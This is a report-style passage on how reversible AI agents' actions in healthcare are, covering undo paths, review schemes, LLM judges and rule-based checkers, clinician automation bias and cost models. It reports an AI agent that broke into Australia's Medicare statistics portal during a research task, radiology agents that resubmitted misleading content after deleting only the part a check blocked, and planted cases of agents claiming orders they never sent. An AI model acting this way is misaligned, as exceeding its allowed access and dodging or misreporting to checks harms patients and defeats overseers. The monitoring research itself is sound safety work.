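A message to a relative can do more damage. An agent might text a reminder of Ms Jones's appointment at an abortion clinic to the emergency contact on her chart, who is her father. An apology to him would only confirm what the text said. The clinic can still help her, for instance by asking whether she is safe at home, but this compensates for the disclosure rather than reversing it.

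A report to the authorities prompts other people to act. If an agent wrongly reports a family for child abuse, the agency can close the case, but by then a social worker may have questioned the children and called their school. A report that understates the risks can leave a child in danger. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Reportedly Introduces Errors in Critical Child Protection Court Report* describes a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who reportedly used ChatGPT to draft a court report. The report contained mistakes and understated the risks to the child. A worker can send the court a corrected version before it decides, but that doesn't retract the sensitive details about the family that the worker in Victoria allegedly gave to OpenAI.

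It is often impossible to find out who has seen disclosed information. A contractor for the government of New South Wales uploaded a spreadsheet of flood victims' data, including some health information, to ChatGPT. The agency found no evidence that any third party had seen it, but this could be hard to monitor, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*. The agency later strengthened its safeguards, which helps prevent future disclosures but doesn't reverse this one.

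Some exposed information can be made useless, because it only has value while a system accepts it. After a breach at the phone company Optus exposed 36,900 Medicare numbers, the Australian government planned to replace the affected cards, with slightly different numbers, in three to four weeks (iTnews, *Services Australia now has the Optus data it asked for*). A medical history can't be replaced in this way. iTnews' *MediSecure data breach affects about 12.9 million Australians* reports that a breach at a former prescription service exposed the names of people's drugs and the reasons for prescribing them. The government could do little except urge people not to look for the data. A hospital should therefore be more willing to let an agent handle an identity number than a diagnosis, even though a security team might consider the number more sensitive.

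### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into a health data system by itself. The agent belonged to OpenAI, which was using it internally and without the usual safeguards of its public models. Its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November:

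| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from one government institute, then breaks into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has found and recorded the incident in a review of past activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
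| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| 19 September | By now the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials know |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public a few days later. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes 18 July as its date, but the released documents put the breach in June.

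The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, which researchers often use. The agent took public and non-public data. It also read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the same account of the data, and the government also said no personal information was involved.

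Staff could reverse part of this by deleting the test file and repairing the weakness. They also closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. They couldn't make the non-public data secret again, but that hardly mattered in this case, because the deputy prime minister described the information as "not particularly sensitive" and it has since become public.

The same sequence of events would have been very serious if it had involved patients' records. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the government, and its security team knew for the last 29 of them. A copy of a patient's record can spread in minutes. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand the facts first, and that it should have given notice sooner with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's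 email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Earlier notice would have let the government close the portal before anyone else used the same weakness, but it would not have undone the disclosure.

### Decisions that can be designed to be reversible

Disclosures are the hardest of these actions to make reversible. Decisions about access to care are much easier, because rule-makers can choose what happens during a dispute. If care continues, the dispute is about money, which can be repaid.

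Medicaid already works this way for many existing services. Under federal rules, someone who asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect can generally keep their care until the decision. Medicare has a similar rule for hospital discharge. A patient who asks for an independent review by the day they are due to leave can stay while the reviewer decides, paying only their usual share for the extra days. Under a rule like that, Mrs Hill would have stayed in the nursing facility during her appeal and, at worst, received a bill.

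If the patient loses the appeal, the state may try to recover the cost of the extra Medicaid services, so people with little money may give up care they are entitled to rather than risk the bill. The patient also has to understand the notice and reply in time, often within about ten days. It would be safer to continue care automatically when an algorithm has cut it, and to recover the money only from people who were dishonest.

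Continued benefits don't help someone who is asking for a new treatment, but automatic approval can. About a month before WISeR began, one of the participating companies, Innovaccer, told CMS that it would approve every request until its software was ready. Innovaccer presented this as a last resort, but it was a sensible default because a wrong approval would mainly waste money. WISeR also now exempts doctors and other providers with a good record. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) says that those with an average approval rate of at least 80% learned on 1 June that they would be exempt for a year.

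CMS could go further and treat any request as approved if the company hasn't answered within 72 hours. The patient who waited 83 days would have had an answer on day three. The main objection is that some of these treatments are irreversible. Kyphoplasty, one of the procedures that doctors complained about, involves injecting cement into a broken bone in the spine, and a refund can't undo that if the patient didn't need it. Automatic approval carries little risk for a course of physiotherapy, but for kyphoplasty CMS should instead require a clinician to answer by the deadline and fine the company if nobody does.

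## Will a mistake be noticed while it can still be undone?

Automatic approval takes effect at its deadline whether or not anyone spots a mistake. Most other undo paths do nothing until somebody does, so their success depends on two chances:

*chance of undoing a mistake = chance that someone notices it in time × chance that the reversal then works*

"In time" means early enough to finish the reversal before the undo window closes. Where a hospital relies on reviewers, the chance that a mistake is noticed in time depends on the share of actions they check in time and the share of mistakes they recognise when they check.

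### One set of mistakes, three ways of reviewing

Suppose a clinic's agent sends 10,000 prescription renewals a month, spread evenly over day and night, and 2% of them (200) are wrong. Every patient collects the drug eight hours after the renewal is sent. A reviewer who checks a wrong renewal recognises the error half the time, and nine out of ten cancellations work.

| Review scheme | Mistakes reviewed in time | Mistakes recognised in time | Mistakes undone |
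|---|---|---|---|
| Every renewal, within an hour | 200 | 100 | 90 |
| Every renewal, once a day | 67 | 33 | 30 |
| A 10% sample at the end of the month | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A 5% sample at the end of the month | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

By the time the daily review starts, two thirds of the mistakes can no longer be undone, because only renewals from the last eight hours are still at the pharmacy. Even if the reviewers recognised every mistake, the clinic would undo only 60, fewer than the 90 it undoes when reviewers who recognise half the mistakes check renewals straight away. If the same staff read the same renewals in six batches a day instead of one, no renewal would wait more than four hours for review, and the clinic would undo about 90 mistakes instead of 30. It would need someone to work at night.

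The monthly sample would catch very few mistakes in time to undo them. At 10%, the clinic would catch one in time for one patient about every ten months, and at 5%, one every 20 months. Pharmacists and patients would notice some mistakes under any of these schemes, and a late discovery can still stop someone taking the rest of the tablets. But a sample of this kind, which Utah plans for the last phase of its pilot, can't be the main way to recall wrong prescriptions.

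### What a sample can measure

A sample is much more useful for estimating how often the agent goes wrong. Ten per cent of 10,000 renewals is 1,000, of which about 20 would be wrong. If the reviewers recognised them all, the clinic would estimate an error rate of 2%, plus or minus about 0.9 percentage points. It could then decide whether to keep using the agent, and would probably notice if a software update doubled the rate. But after a month at the doubled rate, the agent would already have sent 400 wrong renewals.

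Doctors have sampled AI-written notes in this way. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. They formally assessed 356 of them (4.7%), recording the type of each error and how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The clinic can learn from this sample which errors the scribe typically makes, but not where the errors are in the other 7,189 notes.

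The estimate also depends on how well the reviewers recognise mistakes. If they recognise only half, they will find ten in the sample and report an error rate of 1% instead of 2%. A clinic can check for this by planting known mistakes among the cases and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Can another AI do the checking?

Few clinics have the staff to check every action within an hour, but software could do it in seconds. Neda Ghafouri tested six AI models as judges of clinical agents in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*. The study started with 193 correct runs of tasks in MedAgentBench, the simulated record system described earlier. Ghafouri then made 416 copies with one planted mistake in each. The mistakes were of eight types:

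- acting on the wrong patient
- multiplying or dividing a dose by ten
- using the wrong unit
- ignoring a laboratory result
- skipping a laboratory check that should come before an order
- misreporting a value from the record
- claiming to have placed an order that the agent never sent
- using the code for a different drug, test or referral

A judge that flags 90% of faulty runs is not useful if it also flags 90% of correct ones. Ghafouri therefore measured discrimination, the share of faulty copies that a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags. This judge would score 0. If it flagged only 10% of the correct runs, it would score 0.8, and a perfect judge would score 1.

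The scores depended mostly on what the judges could see. These are averages for the six judges when Ghafouri asked for an overall verdict on each run:

| What the judges saw | Discrimination when the mistake left the final answer unchanged | Discrimination when it changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the agent's final answer | −0.01 | 0.01 | 56% |
| Also the commands the agent sent | 0.49 | 0.10 | 44% |
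| Also the record system's replies and the agent's reasoning | 0.80 | 0.69 | 8% |

No judge that sees only the final answer could score above zero on the first kind of mistake. If an agent orders potassium without checking the patient's level and then reports that it has placed the order, its report is the same as if it had checked. When judges had the full evidence and were told to examine each step, their discrimination across all the mistakes reached 0.75.

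Most of the later improvement came from the record system's replies. The agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered discrimination for misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because the judges believed the agent's explanation. A reviewer should therefore see the laboratory result itself, not just the agent's account of it.

Checking only the final diagnosis can also miss unsafe decisions made along the way. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed hospital admissions to AI systems in stages, giving them only the evidence available at each point. In the runs based on admissions to one Chinese hospital, 55.2% of those that ended with an acceptable diagnosis included an earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm if followed.

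### Combining judges with fixed rules

Even with the full evidence, the judges missed some errors. Their discrimination for misreported values was only 0.45. In nine of the 40 reviewed runs that judges had wrongly passed as safe, the judge's explanation included the fact that the agent's value contradicted the record. MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, failed to flag four of the nine tenfold overdoses, though every other judge flagged those four.

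Ghafouri also tested a checker that applies fixed rules, such as requiring the right laboratory result before an order. Alone, it caught 71% of the planted mistakes, including every skipped laboratory check, but it missed all the wrong codes. A majority vote of the judges caught 87% of the mistakes, including all the wrong codes. Together, the checker and the judges caught 97%. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% but passed all 38 runs in which the agent placed an order without checking the patient's laboratory results.

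The checker helped because it failed on different cases from the judges. Adding more judges of the same kind helped much less, because they tended to miss the same mistakes. Discrimination rose from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85 for all six. A hospital that adds a second reviewer should therefore check whether the two reviewers miss different mistakes.

The 97% is probably too optimistic for a hospital. Ghafouri wrote the rules and chose the mistakes, and the tasks were short and used simulated records, with only one planted mistake at a time. The study also can't measure how often the checker would raise false alarms on good work, because a run counted as correct only if it passed the checker. The judges were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and stronger commercial models might do better.

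False alarms would also be more of a problem when mistakes are rare. If 1% of an agent's runs were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct, compared with 63% if 5% were faulty. In 10,000 runs with 100 mistakes, the judge would raise about 340 warnings and catch about 85 of the mistakes. Staff could check 340 warnings far more easily than they could review all 10,000 runs, but they would get used to most warnings being wrong.

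### When the record itself misleads

Planted mistakes are easier to find than mistakes the record seems to support, because they contradict the record. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder kind with six agents, including the commercial models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. In a simulated radiology department, the agents recorded whether anyone had passed on an urgent finding, prepared notes for cancer meetings and updated follow-up plans. In nearly half of the 1,638 runs, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, a letter put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

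The researchers checked the agents' actions before they took effect. With ordinary permissions alone, 19.4% of runs contained a serious error. Adding eleven fixed rules reduced this to 16.7%, although that difference could be due to chance, and adding an AI checker as well reduced it to 13.2%. Together, the rules and the AI checker prevented about a third of the serious errors, far below Ghafouri's 97%.

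In one run, a scan showed a blood clot in a patient's lung, and nobody had yet told the treating doctors. The agent recorded this correctly, but also listed a different finding, from the previous day's X-ray, as already communicated. Anyone skimming the entry might have thought the doctors knew about the clot. A rule blocked the entry because the X-ray report belonged to another examination. The agent then removed the statement about the X-ray and asked for someone to tell the doctors about the clot.

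In 41 of the 170 runs in which the checks rightly blocked an entry, a serious error remained, sometimes because the agent deleted only the part that had triggered the block and submitted the misleading content again. Two thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. These caused little delay in the simulation because the agent could revise its entry within seconds, but in a hospital, sending every block to a doctor would take up a lot of the doctor's time.

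A stronger checker may not solve this. When the researchers used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to check two of the agents, serious errors did not fall any further. The agents had usually opened the misleading document, and 58% of their seriously wrong written statements in these cases cited it as a source. A checker that reads the same document can easily reach the same wrong conclusion. Someone who can ring the ward or look at the scan has a better chance of noticing the mistake, because they have evidence the agent did not have.

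Choosing a better agent reduced serious errors more than adding checks to a worse one. With permissions as the only safeguard, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made serious errors in 7.3% of its runs and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in 27.1%. However, the researchers used another Claude model to help draft the scenarios, which may have given Claude Sonnet 5.5 an advantage.

### Agents that act differently each time

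Reviewers will find it hard to learn an agent's usual mistakes and concentrate on them if the agent treats the same case differently each time. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each, with identical inputs, and compared the orders the agents sent. They tested two small models at two temperature settings, which control how much randomness goes into a model's choices.

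The larger model was the least consistent at the higher temperature. It placed an order at least once in 43 of the 50 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 tasks it placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 28 it changed the clinical content, such as the test, the recorded value or the dose. Two randomly chosen runs of the same task would have different orders 78% of the time. With almost no randomness, orders still differed in 11 of the 21 tasks where the model placed any.

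The benchmark's score often didn't show these differences. In 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs got the same verdict even though the orders differed. That verdict was nearly always a failure, so the score mainly missed that the agent was failing in different ways. No agent passed all five runs of a task while changing what it ordered.

These rates don't apply to the best current agents, because both models had fewer than ten billion parameters and the researchers had compressed them to run on an ordinary graphics card. The larger locally run agents in the study by Eminovic and colleagues gave the same result in 87.5–89.3% of repeated runs, but more than one in ten runs still gave a different result.

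Inconsistency also makes mistakes harder to investigate. If an agent orders the wrong dose on Monday and a technician reruns the case on Tuesday, the agent may order the right one, and the technician may conclude that nothing was wrong. A hospital therefore needs to keep the exact order the agent sent and the data it read. The hospital could also run the agent twice before acting and ask a person to review the case whenever the two orders differ. This would catch some of the mistakes the agent makes only sometimes, but none that it makes every time.

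### How often do people miss an AI's mistake?

Clinicians correct many of their own wrong orders within minutes, but several experiments suggest that they are much worse at catching an AI's mistakes. In one, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and 35–45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four. In one draft, a stomach bug was given as the cause of a child's symptoms when the child had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, and only five of the 20 physicians noticed.

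PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty drafts, yet 90% of the physicians found the drafts trustworthy. The experiment didn't include physicians writing their own replies, so it can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes without the AI. But it closely resembles an approval gate, in which a busy person reads a fluent draft and decides whether to send it.

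Pharmacists did much better in a randomised trial, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025). Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images. Without AI, they rejected 81.2% of the wrong fills. When an AI wrongly approved a fill, they still rejected it 76.7% of the time, or 83.3% if the AI also displayed how confident it was. Those last two rates differ by only two rejections, 23 versus 25 out of 30, because each pharmacist saw only two wrong approvals.

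The pharmacists could see both images and check the answer, while the physicians would have had to suspect a missing diagnosis. The trial also made mistakes unusually common. About a quarter of the bottles held the wrong drug, and the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from over 98% to 79%. A pharmacist who sees one wrong fill in 70 may be less alert.

Physicians can be more likely to accept an AI's mistake when a cited source seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. When a physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. The rate was 34.8% (8 of 23 cases) when physicians thought a cited source supported the AI and 92% (23 of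 25) when they thought none did.

The AI still raised the physicians' accuracy overall, from 70.8% to 82.6%. It led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. But these physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Someone approving an agent's order usually sees the order first and may never form their own view.

Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT on six cases. The other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six, and their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower. Some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice, since no group worked without AI.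 But *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by a wrong AI suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

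Harmful advice also gets past clinicians in practice. Chen and colleagues cite a deployment in which 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical record.

In the renewal example, if reviewers recognised only a third of the wrong renewals, as the physicians did with the faulty drafts, the clinic would undo 60 of the 200 by checking every renewal within an hour. If they recognised 80%, roughly as the pharmacists did, it would undo 144. For the riskiest drugs, the clinic could ask reviewers to decide from the patient's record before they see what the agent chose, although this takes longer.

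### From noticing to repair

An agent might not correct a decision when a reviewer rejects it. Chen and colleagues tested this on 150 errors that AI systems made in their replayed cases. At the first error, they either just told the system to reconsider, or explained the problem, the correct action and the reason for it. Telling the system to reconsider resolved 24.8% of the errors, while the explanation resolved 73.6%.

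After the fuller correction, however, the system made a new, potentially unsafe decision within the next two stages of the case in 30.2% of runs, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. The cases were simulations based on past records, so no patients were harmed.

In the example, the clinic's reviewers recognised 100 mistakes in time. If the clinic left the repairs to its agent, and a rejection alone worked only a quarter of the time, it would undo 25 of them instead of 90. A member of staff should therefore cancel the prescription directly. If the agent continues to handle that patient's care, someone should also check its next few decisions.

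## What does an undo path cost, and when is it worth the cost?

The clinic in that example would have to pay people to read renewals and call patients, and pay for software that lets them cancel a prescription. It would pay most of this even in a month when the agent made no mistakes. For some actions, the harm an undo path prevents far outweighs its cost. For others, asking a person first is cheaper, and very minor actions may not be worth safeguarding at all.

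### What a hospital pays for

An agent's software has to save what an undo would need every time the agent acts, because nobody knows in advance which actions will turn out to be wrong. But health record systems don't always save enough. In a pilot trial of alerts about blood thinners, *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, the record system kept no copy of the original order when an alert led a doctor to change it, so the researchers had to redesign their data collection to capture it.

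Storing old versions of a medication list is probably cheap, but someone also has to test that each undo works. Waghmare and Sufi list such testing as one condition for claiming that an action is restorable. Even simple safety features can go wrong. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a hospital that added an identity check to its ordering system. The check came on in every department instead of just one, and technicians had to remove it to fix it. In testing, it sometimes failed to appear. It also stopped doctors who had picked the wrong patient from ordering anything for that patient for the rest of the visit. A similar fault in an undo system could stop a doctor from correcting an agent's order.

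Early reversals take little staff time. When clinicians cancelled an order within 30 minutes, they placed the new one an average of 1.4 minutes later, according to Spector and colleagues. Late reversals can be expensive, costing up to about $50,000 if the patient needs andexanet. But staff may well spend more time checking actions than reversing them. At two minutes each, checking the clinic's 10,000 monthly renewals would take a pharmacist 333 hours, while recalling 90 wrong ones at half an hour each would take 45.

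Holding back an action can also harm the patient. *Planning for the Unexpected and Unintended Effects of mHealth Interventions* cites a trial by Strom and colleagues, published in 2010, of an alert that all but blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin together with a common antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% in the control group, but the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. American hospital inspectors expect a pharmacist to review nearly every order before anyone dispenses the drug, but they make an exception where waiting could hurt a critically ill patient, according to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*.

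Requests for approval interrupt people, and interruptions cause mistakes. In a simulated chemotherapy clinic, nurses made more errors programming pumps and giving injections when interrupted, and missed more errors when checking drugs (*Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*). An approval request that could prevent one mistake could therefore cause another if it reaches a nurse who is setting up a pump.

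Some reversals also require repeating a test. Another blood draw is a small burden, but a second CT scan adds radiation and a second biopsy can cause bleeding. These harms fall on the patient, so they won't show up in the hospital's budget.

### Checks at the moment of ordering

The best measurements of the burden of asking for confirmation before an action come from checks on doctors' own orders. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups and examined 901,776 ordering sessions. One group ordered as usual. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the second group saw the patient's name, sex and age and clicked once to confirm them, while the third had to type in the patient's initials, sex and age before they could open the order screen.

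The click cut the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%. The typing cut them by 40% but added 6.6 seconds to each session.

Later studies found effects of a similar size, though they weren't randomised. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) tested a box that asked doctors in five emergency departments to confirm the patient's identity and stayed open for at least 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 according to NEJM Journal Watch, and were still 24.8% below the old rate two years later. The box took doctors 4.2 seconds on average and about two minutes a shift, which came to 1.5 hours for each mistake prevented. After the hospital with the faulty identity check fixed it, it had 35% fewer wrong-patient orders over eight weeks. The check added 6.2 seconds per session at first,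 and 4.0 for people who were used to it.

Adelman and colleagues' typing check may have taken more time per mistake prevented. In a later trial in New York, about 88 of every 100,000 sessions involved the wrong patient. At that rate, typing would prevent 35 mistakes per 100,000 sessions and take 183 hours, or about five hours for each mistake prevented.

These hours achieve less than they seem to. All three studies counted retract-and-reorder events, which are mistakes that the clinician noticed and cancelled within minutes. Preventing one saves a doctor a little time. The check is worth hours of work only if it also prevents mistakes that nobody catches. It probably does, but the studies didn't measure this. Some uncaught mistakes would be very serious. *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (Lambert, 2022) reports that Adelman and colleagues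 estimated 5,246 wrong-patient orders in a single year and rated 166 of them as life-threatening.

A check can reduce errors without interrupting doctors. AHRQ's *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety* summarises Adelman's second randomised trial, which tested patient photographs. A photograph in the chart's banner reduced wrong-patient orders about as well as one in a pop-up box that doctors had to click. Adelman concluded that adding the pop-up was probably not worth the extra burden.

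Patient photographs are also cheap. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied 2.6 million orders in a Boston emergency department. There were 133 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 when the chart showed a photograph and 186 when it didn't. The department spent less than $1,600 on six handheld devices and expected running costs of about $1,000 a year. If the photographs caused the whole difference, the equipment cost about $8 per mistake prevented in the first year, not counting registration staff time. The sickest patients were less likely to have a photograph, but the benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Rzewnicki and colleagues found that photographs were associated with 40% lower odds of a wrong-patient event at the children's hospital system they studied.

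Other sensible precautions have failed. US guidance used to recommend that clinicians have only one patient's record open at a time. A randomised trial of 3,356 clinicians, *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, compared this with a limit of four. It found 90.7 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000 in the one-record group and 88.0 in the four-record group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was a weak test, because clinicians who could open four records mostly used one. Some clinicians also got around such limits by borrowing a colleague's login or giving orders aloud, and the guidance has now dropped the recommendation, as Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*.

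A photograph of the patient might help someone who approves an agent's orders, but it won't help an agent that has opened the wrong chart. Requiring the agent to type the patient's initials won't help either, because it would copy them correctly from the wrong chart. Lambert tested a check that would work better for agents, an alert that appears when nothing on the patient's list of diagnoses explains the drug. After the alert was introduced, the rate at which doctors abandoned an order before signing it and placed it for another patient rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders. The alert probably helped them notice more mistakes, but the study had no control group and ran through the pandemic, and the number of wrong-patient orders that doctors cancelled after signing didn't clearly change.

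### Comparing the costs for a single action

A simple model shows when an undo path is cheaper than asking first. All the values in this table are invented.

| Letter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | Cost of the undo system per action, including the watching | $0.50 |
| *p* | Chance that the action is wrong | 0.01 |
| *q* | Share of mistakes that staff reverse in time | 0.6 |
| *r* | Cost of reversing one mistake | $200 |
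| *H* | Harm from a mistake that nobody reverses or stops | Varies |
| *a* | Cost of a person's approval | $5 |
| *d* | Cost of the delay while the action waits | $3 |
| *s* | Share of mistakes that the approver stops | 0.8 |

If the agent acts and staff can undo its mistakes, the average cost per action is

*u + p(qr + (1 − q)H)*

If the agent asks first and there is no undo path, it is

*a + d + p(1 − s)H*

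With no safeguard at all, the cost is simply *pH*. A hospital can also use both safeguards, so that staff reverse some of the mistakes the approver lets through. That costs

*u + a + d + p(1 − s)(qr + (1 − q)H)*

| Harm from an uncorrected mistake | No safeguard | Act, with undo | Ask first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $5.00 | $3.70 | $9.00 | $9.14 |
| $3,150 | $31.50 | $14.30 | $14.30 | $11.26 |
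| $20,000 | $200.00 | $81.70 | $48.00 | $24.74 |

At $500, perhaps the cost of a needless clinic visit, undo is the cheapest choice. At $20,000, perhaps a short hospital stay, asking first costs much less than relying on undo. The two are equal when

*H = (a + d − u − pqr) ÷ (p(s − q)) = 6.30 ÷ 0.002 = $3,150*

With these values, undo is better than no safeguard once the harm exceeds about $283. Combining undo with asking first is cheapest above $2,200, and asking first alone is never cheapest. The figures in the last column are somewhat optimistic because they are based on staff reversing 60% of the mistakes the approver missed, and those may be the hardest to spot.

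The result depends heavily on *u*. Fifty cents might be realistic if software monitors the actions. If a pharmacist reviews every action afterwards, at $5 each, *u* rises to $5.50 and the break-even point falls from $3,150 to $650. The hospital then pays for the same review whether it happens before or after the action, so acting first does little more than avoid the delay.

Whoever chooses the safeguard may not bear the harm. Suppose a company expects to pay only $200 for a mistake that does $20,000 of damage, under a liability cap like the one originally in Doctronic's terms. Each action costs the company $8.40 if it asks first, $2.50 with undo and $2.00 with no safeguard. Having no safeguard is cheapest for the company, but it costs society $200 per action.

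Some engineers use a simpler rule that depends only on how far an action reaches and how easily someone can reverse it. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) applies one to software that repairs online services:

*rollback confidence = 1 − relative reach × (1 − reversibility)*

The software scores each action on its reversibility and reach. It acts alone if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. Restoring an old configuration has a reversibility of 0.90, while restarting a service has 0.10. The rule measures reach relative to the widest-reaching action under consideration, so a restart's score depends on the other options. A restart scores 0.10 if it is the widest-reaching option, but 0.64 if another option reaches two and a half times as far, and the software may then go ahead without asking. A hospital that copied this rule could let an agent prescribe a dangerous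 drug without asking because a more dangerous one was also an option.

### When approvers miss more, or waiting does harm

The hypothetical approver stops 80% of mistakes, which is optimistic because the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught only about a third. This table shows the results when an uncorrected mistake causes $20,000 of harm and acting with undo costs $81.70.

| Change to the example | Cost of asking first | Harm above which asking first beats undo |
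|---|---|---|
| None | $48.00 | $3,150 |
| The approver stops 70% | $68.00 | $6,300 |
| The approver stops 60% | $88.00 | Never |
| The approver stops a third | $141.33 | Never |
| The delay costs $50 instead of $3 | $95.00 | $26,650 |

Requiring approval before an AI acts prevents more severe harm than an undo path only if the approver stops a larger share of mistakes than staff would reverse. If both shares are 60%, the patient is equally likely to come to harm either way, but having a human approve every action costs the hospital more and causes delay.

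The problem might not show up in the hospital's accounts, because an approver who clicks without reading takes less time, so *a* falls as *s* falls. If approvals drop to $1 each and the approver stops only 30% of mistakes, asking first costs $144, although the department appears more efficient. Approvers are more likely to stop reading when there are many requests. At $5 each, the 1.6 requests per harmless run in Waghmare and Sufi's replay would cost $8 a run, and a busy approver would be under pressure to hurry.

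The undo path can also work less well in practice than in theory. When the clinic reviewed its renewals once a day, it reversed 30 of 200 mistakes, so its *q* was 0.15. At that value, asking first costs less than undo when the harm exceeds about $1,100.

The cost of delay, *d*, is an average and can mislead, because a wait that most patients wouldn't notice could kill someone in septic shock. A hospital that uses one average for all orders will hold some that should go at once and rush others that could wait until morning. It would be better to calculate *d* separately for emergencies.

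### Keeping a choice open

An undo path also lets a hospital act now and change course when it learns more, a benefit the model leaves out. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why such flexibility has a value of its own. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build on a wild valley. It can't get the valley back once it builds, but if it waits, it can still build next year, when it may know more about what the valley is worth. Comparing average outcomes as they look today ignores this difference and favours building too soon. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

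In an invented example, Mrs King has a lump in her thyroid gland, with a 40% chance that it is dangerous. Her doctor scores each outcome out of 100. Removing the gland now scores 80 whatever the lump is, because she would need tablets for life. Leaving the gland alone for good scores 100 if the lump is harmless and 40 if it is dangerous, an average of 76, so surgery looks slightly better.

But suppose a scan in six months will show which kind of lump it is. If it is harmless, she keeps the gland and scores 100. If it is dangerous, a surgeon removes it then, with a slightly worse score of 78. The average for waiting is

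*0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 78 = 91.2*

That is 11.2 points better than operating now, entirely because of the scan. Without it, waiting would only postpone the same uncertain decision.

Waiting may be irreversible too. If a dangerous lump would spread within six months, a late operation might score only 40. Waiting would then average 76, so Mrs King should have the operation now. With the other scores unchanged, waiting is better only if a late operation would score more than 50.

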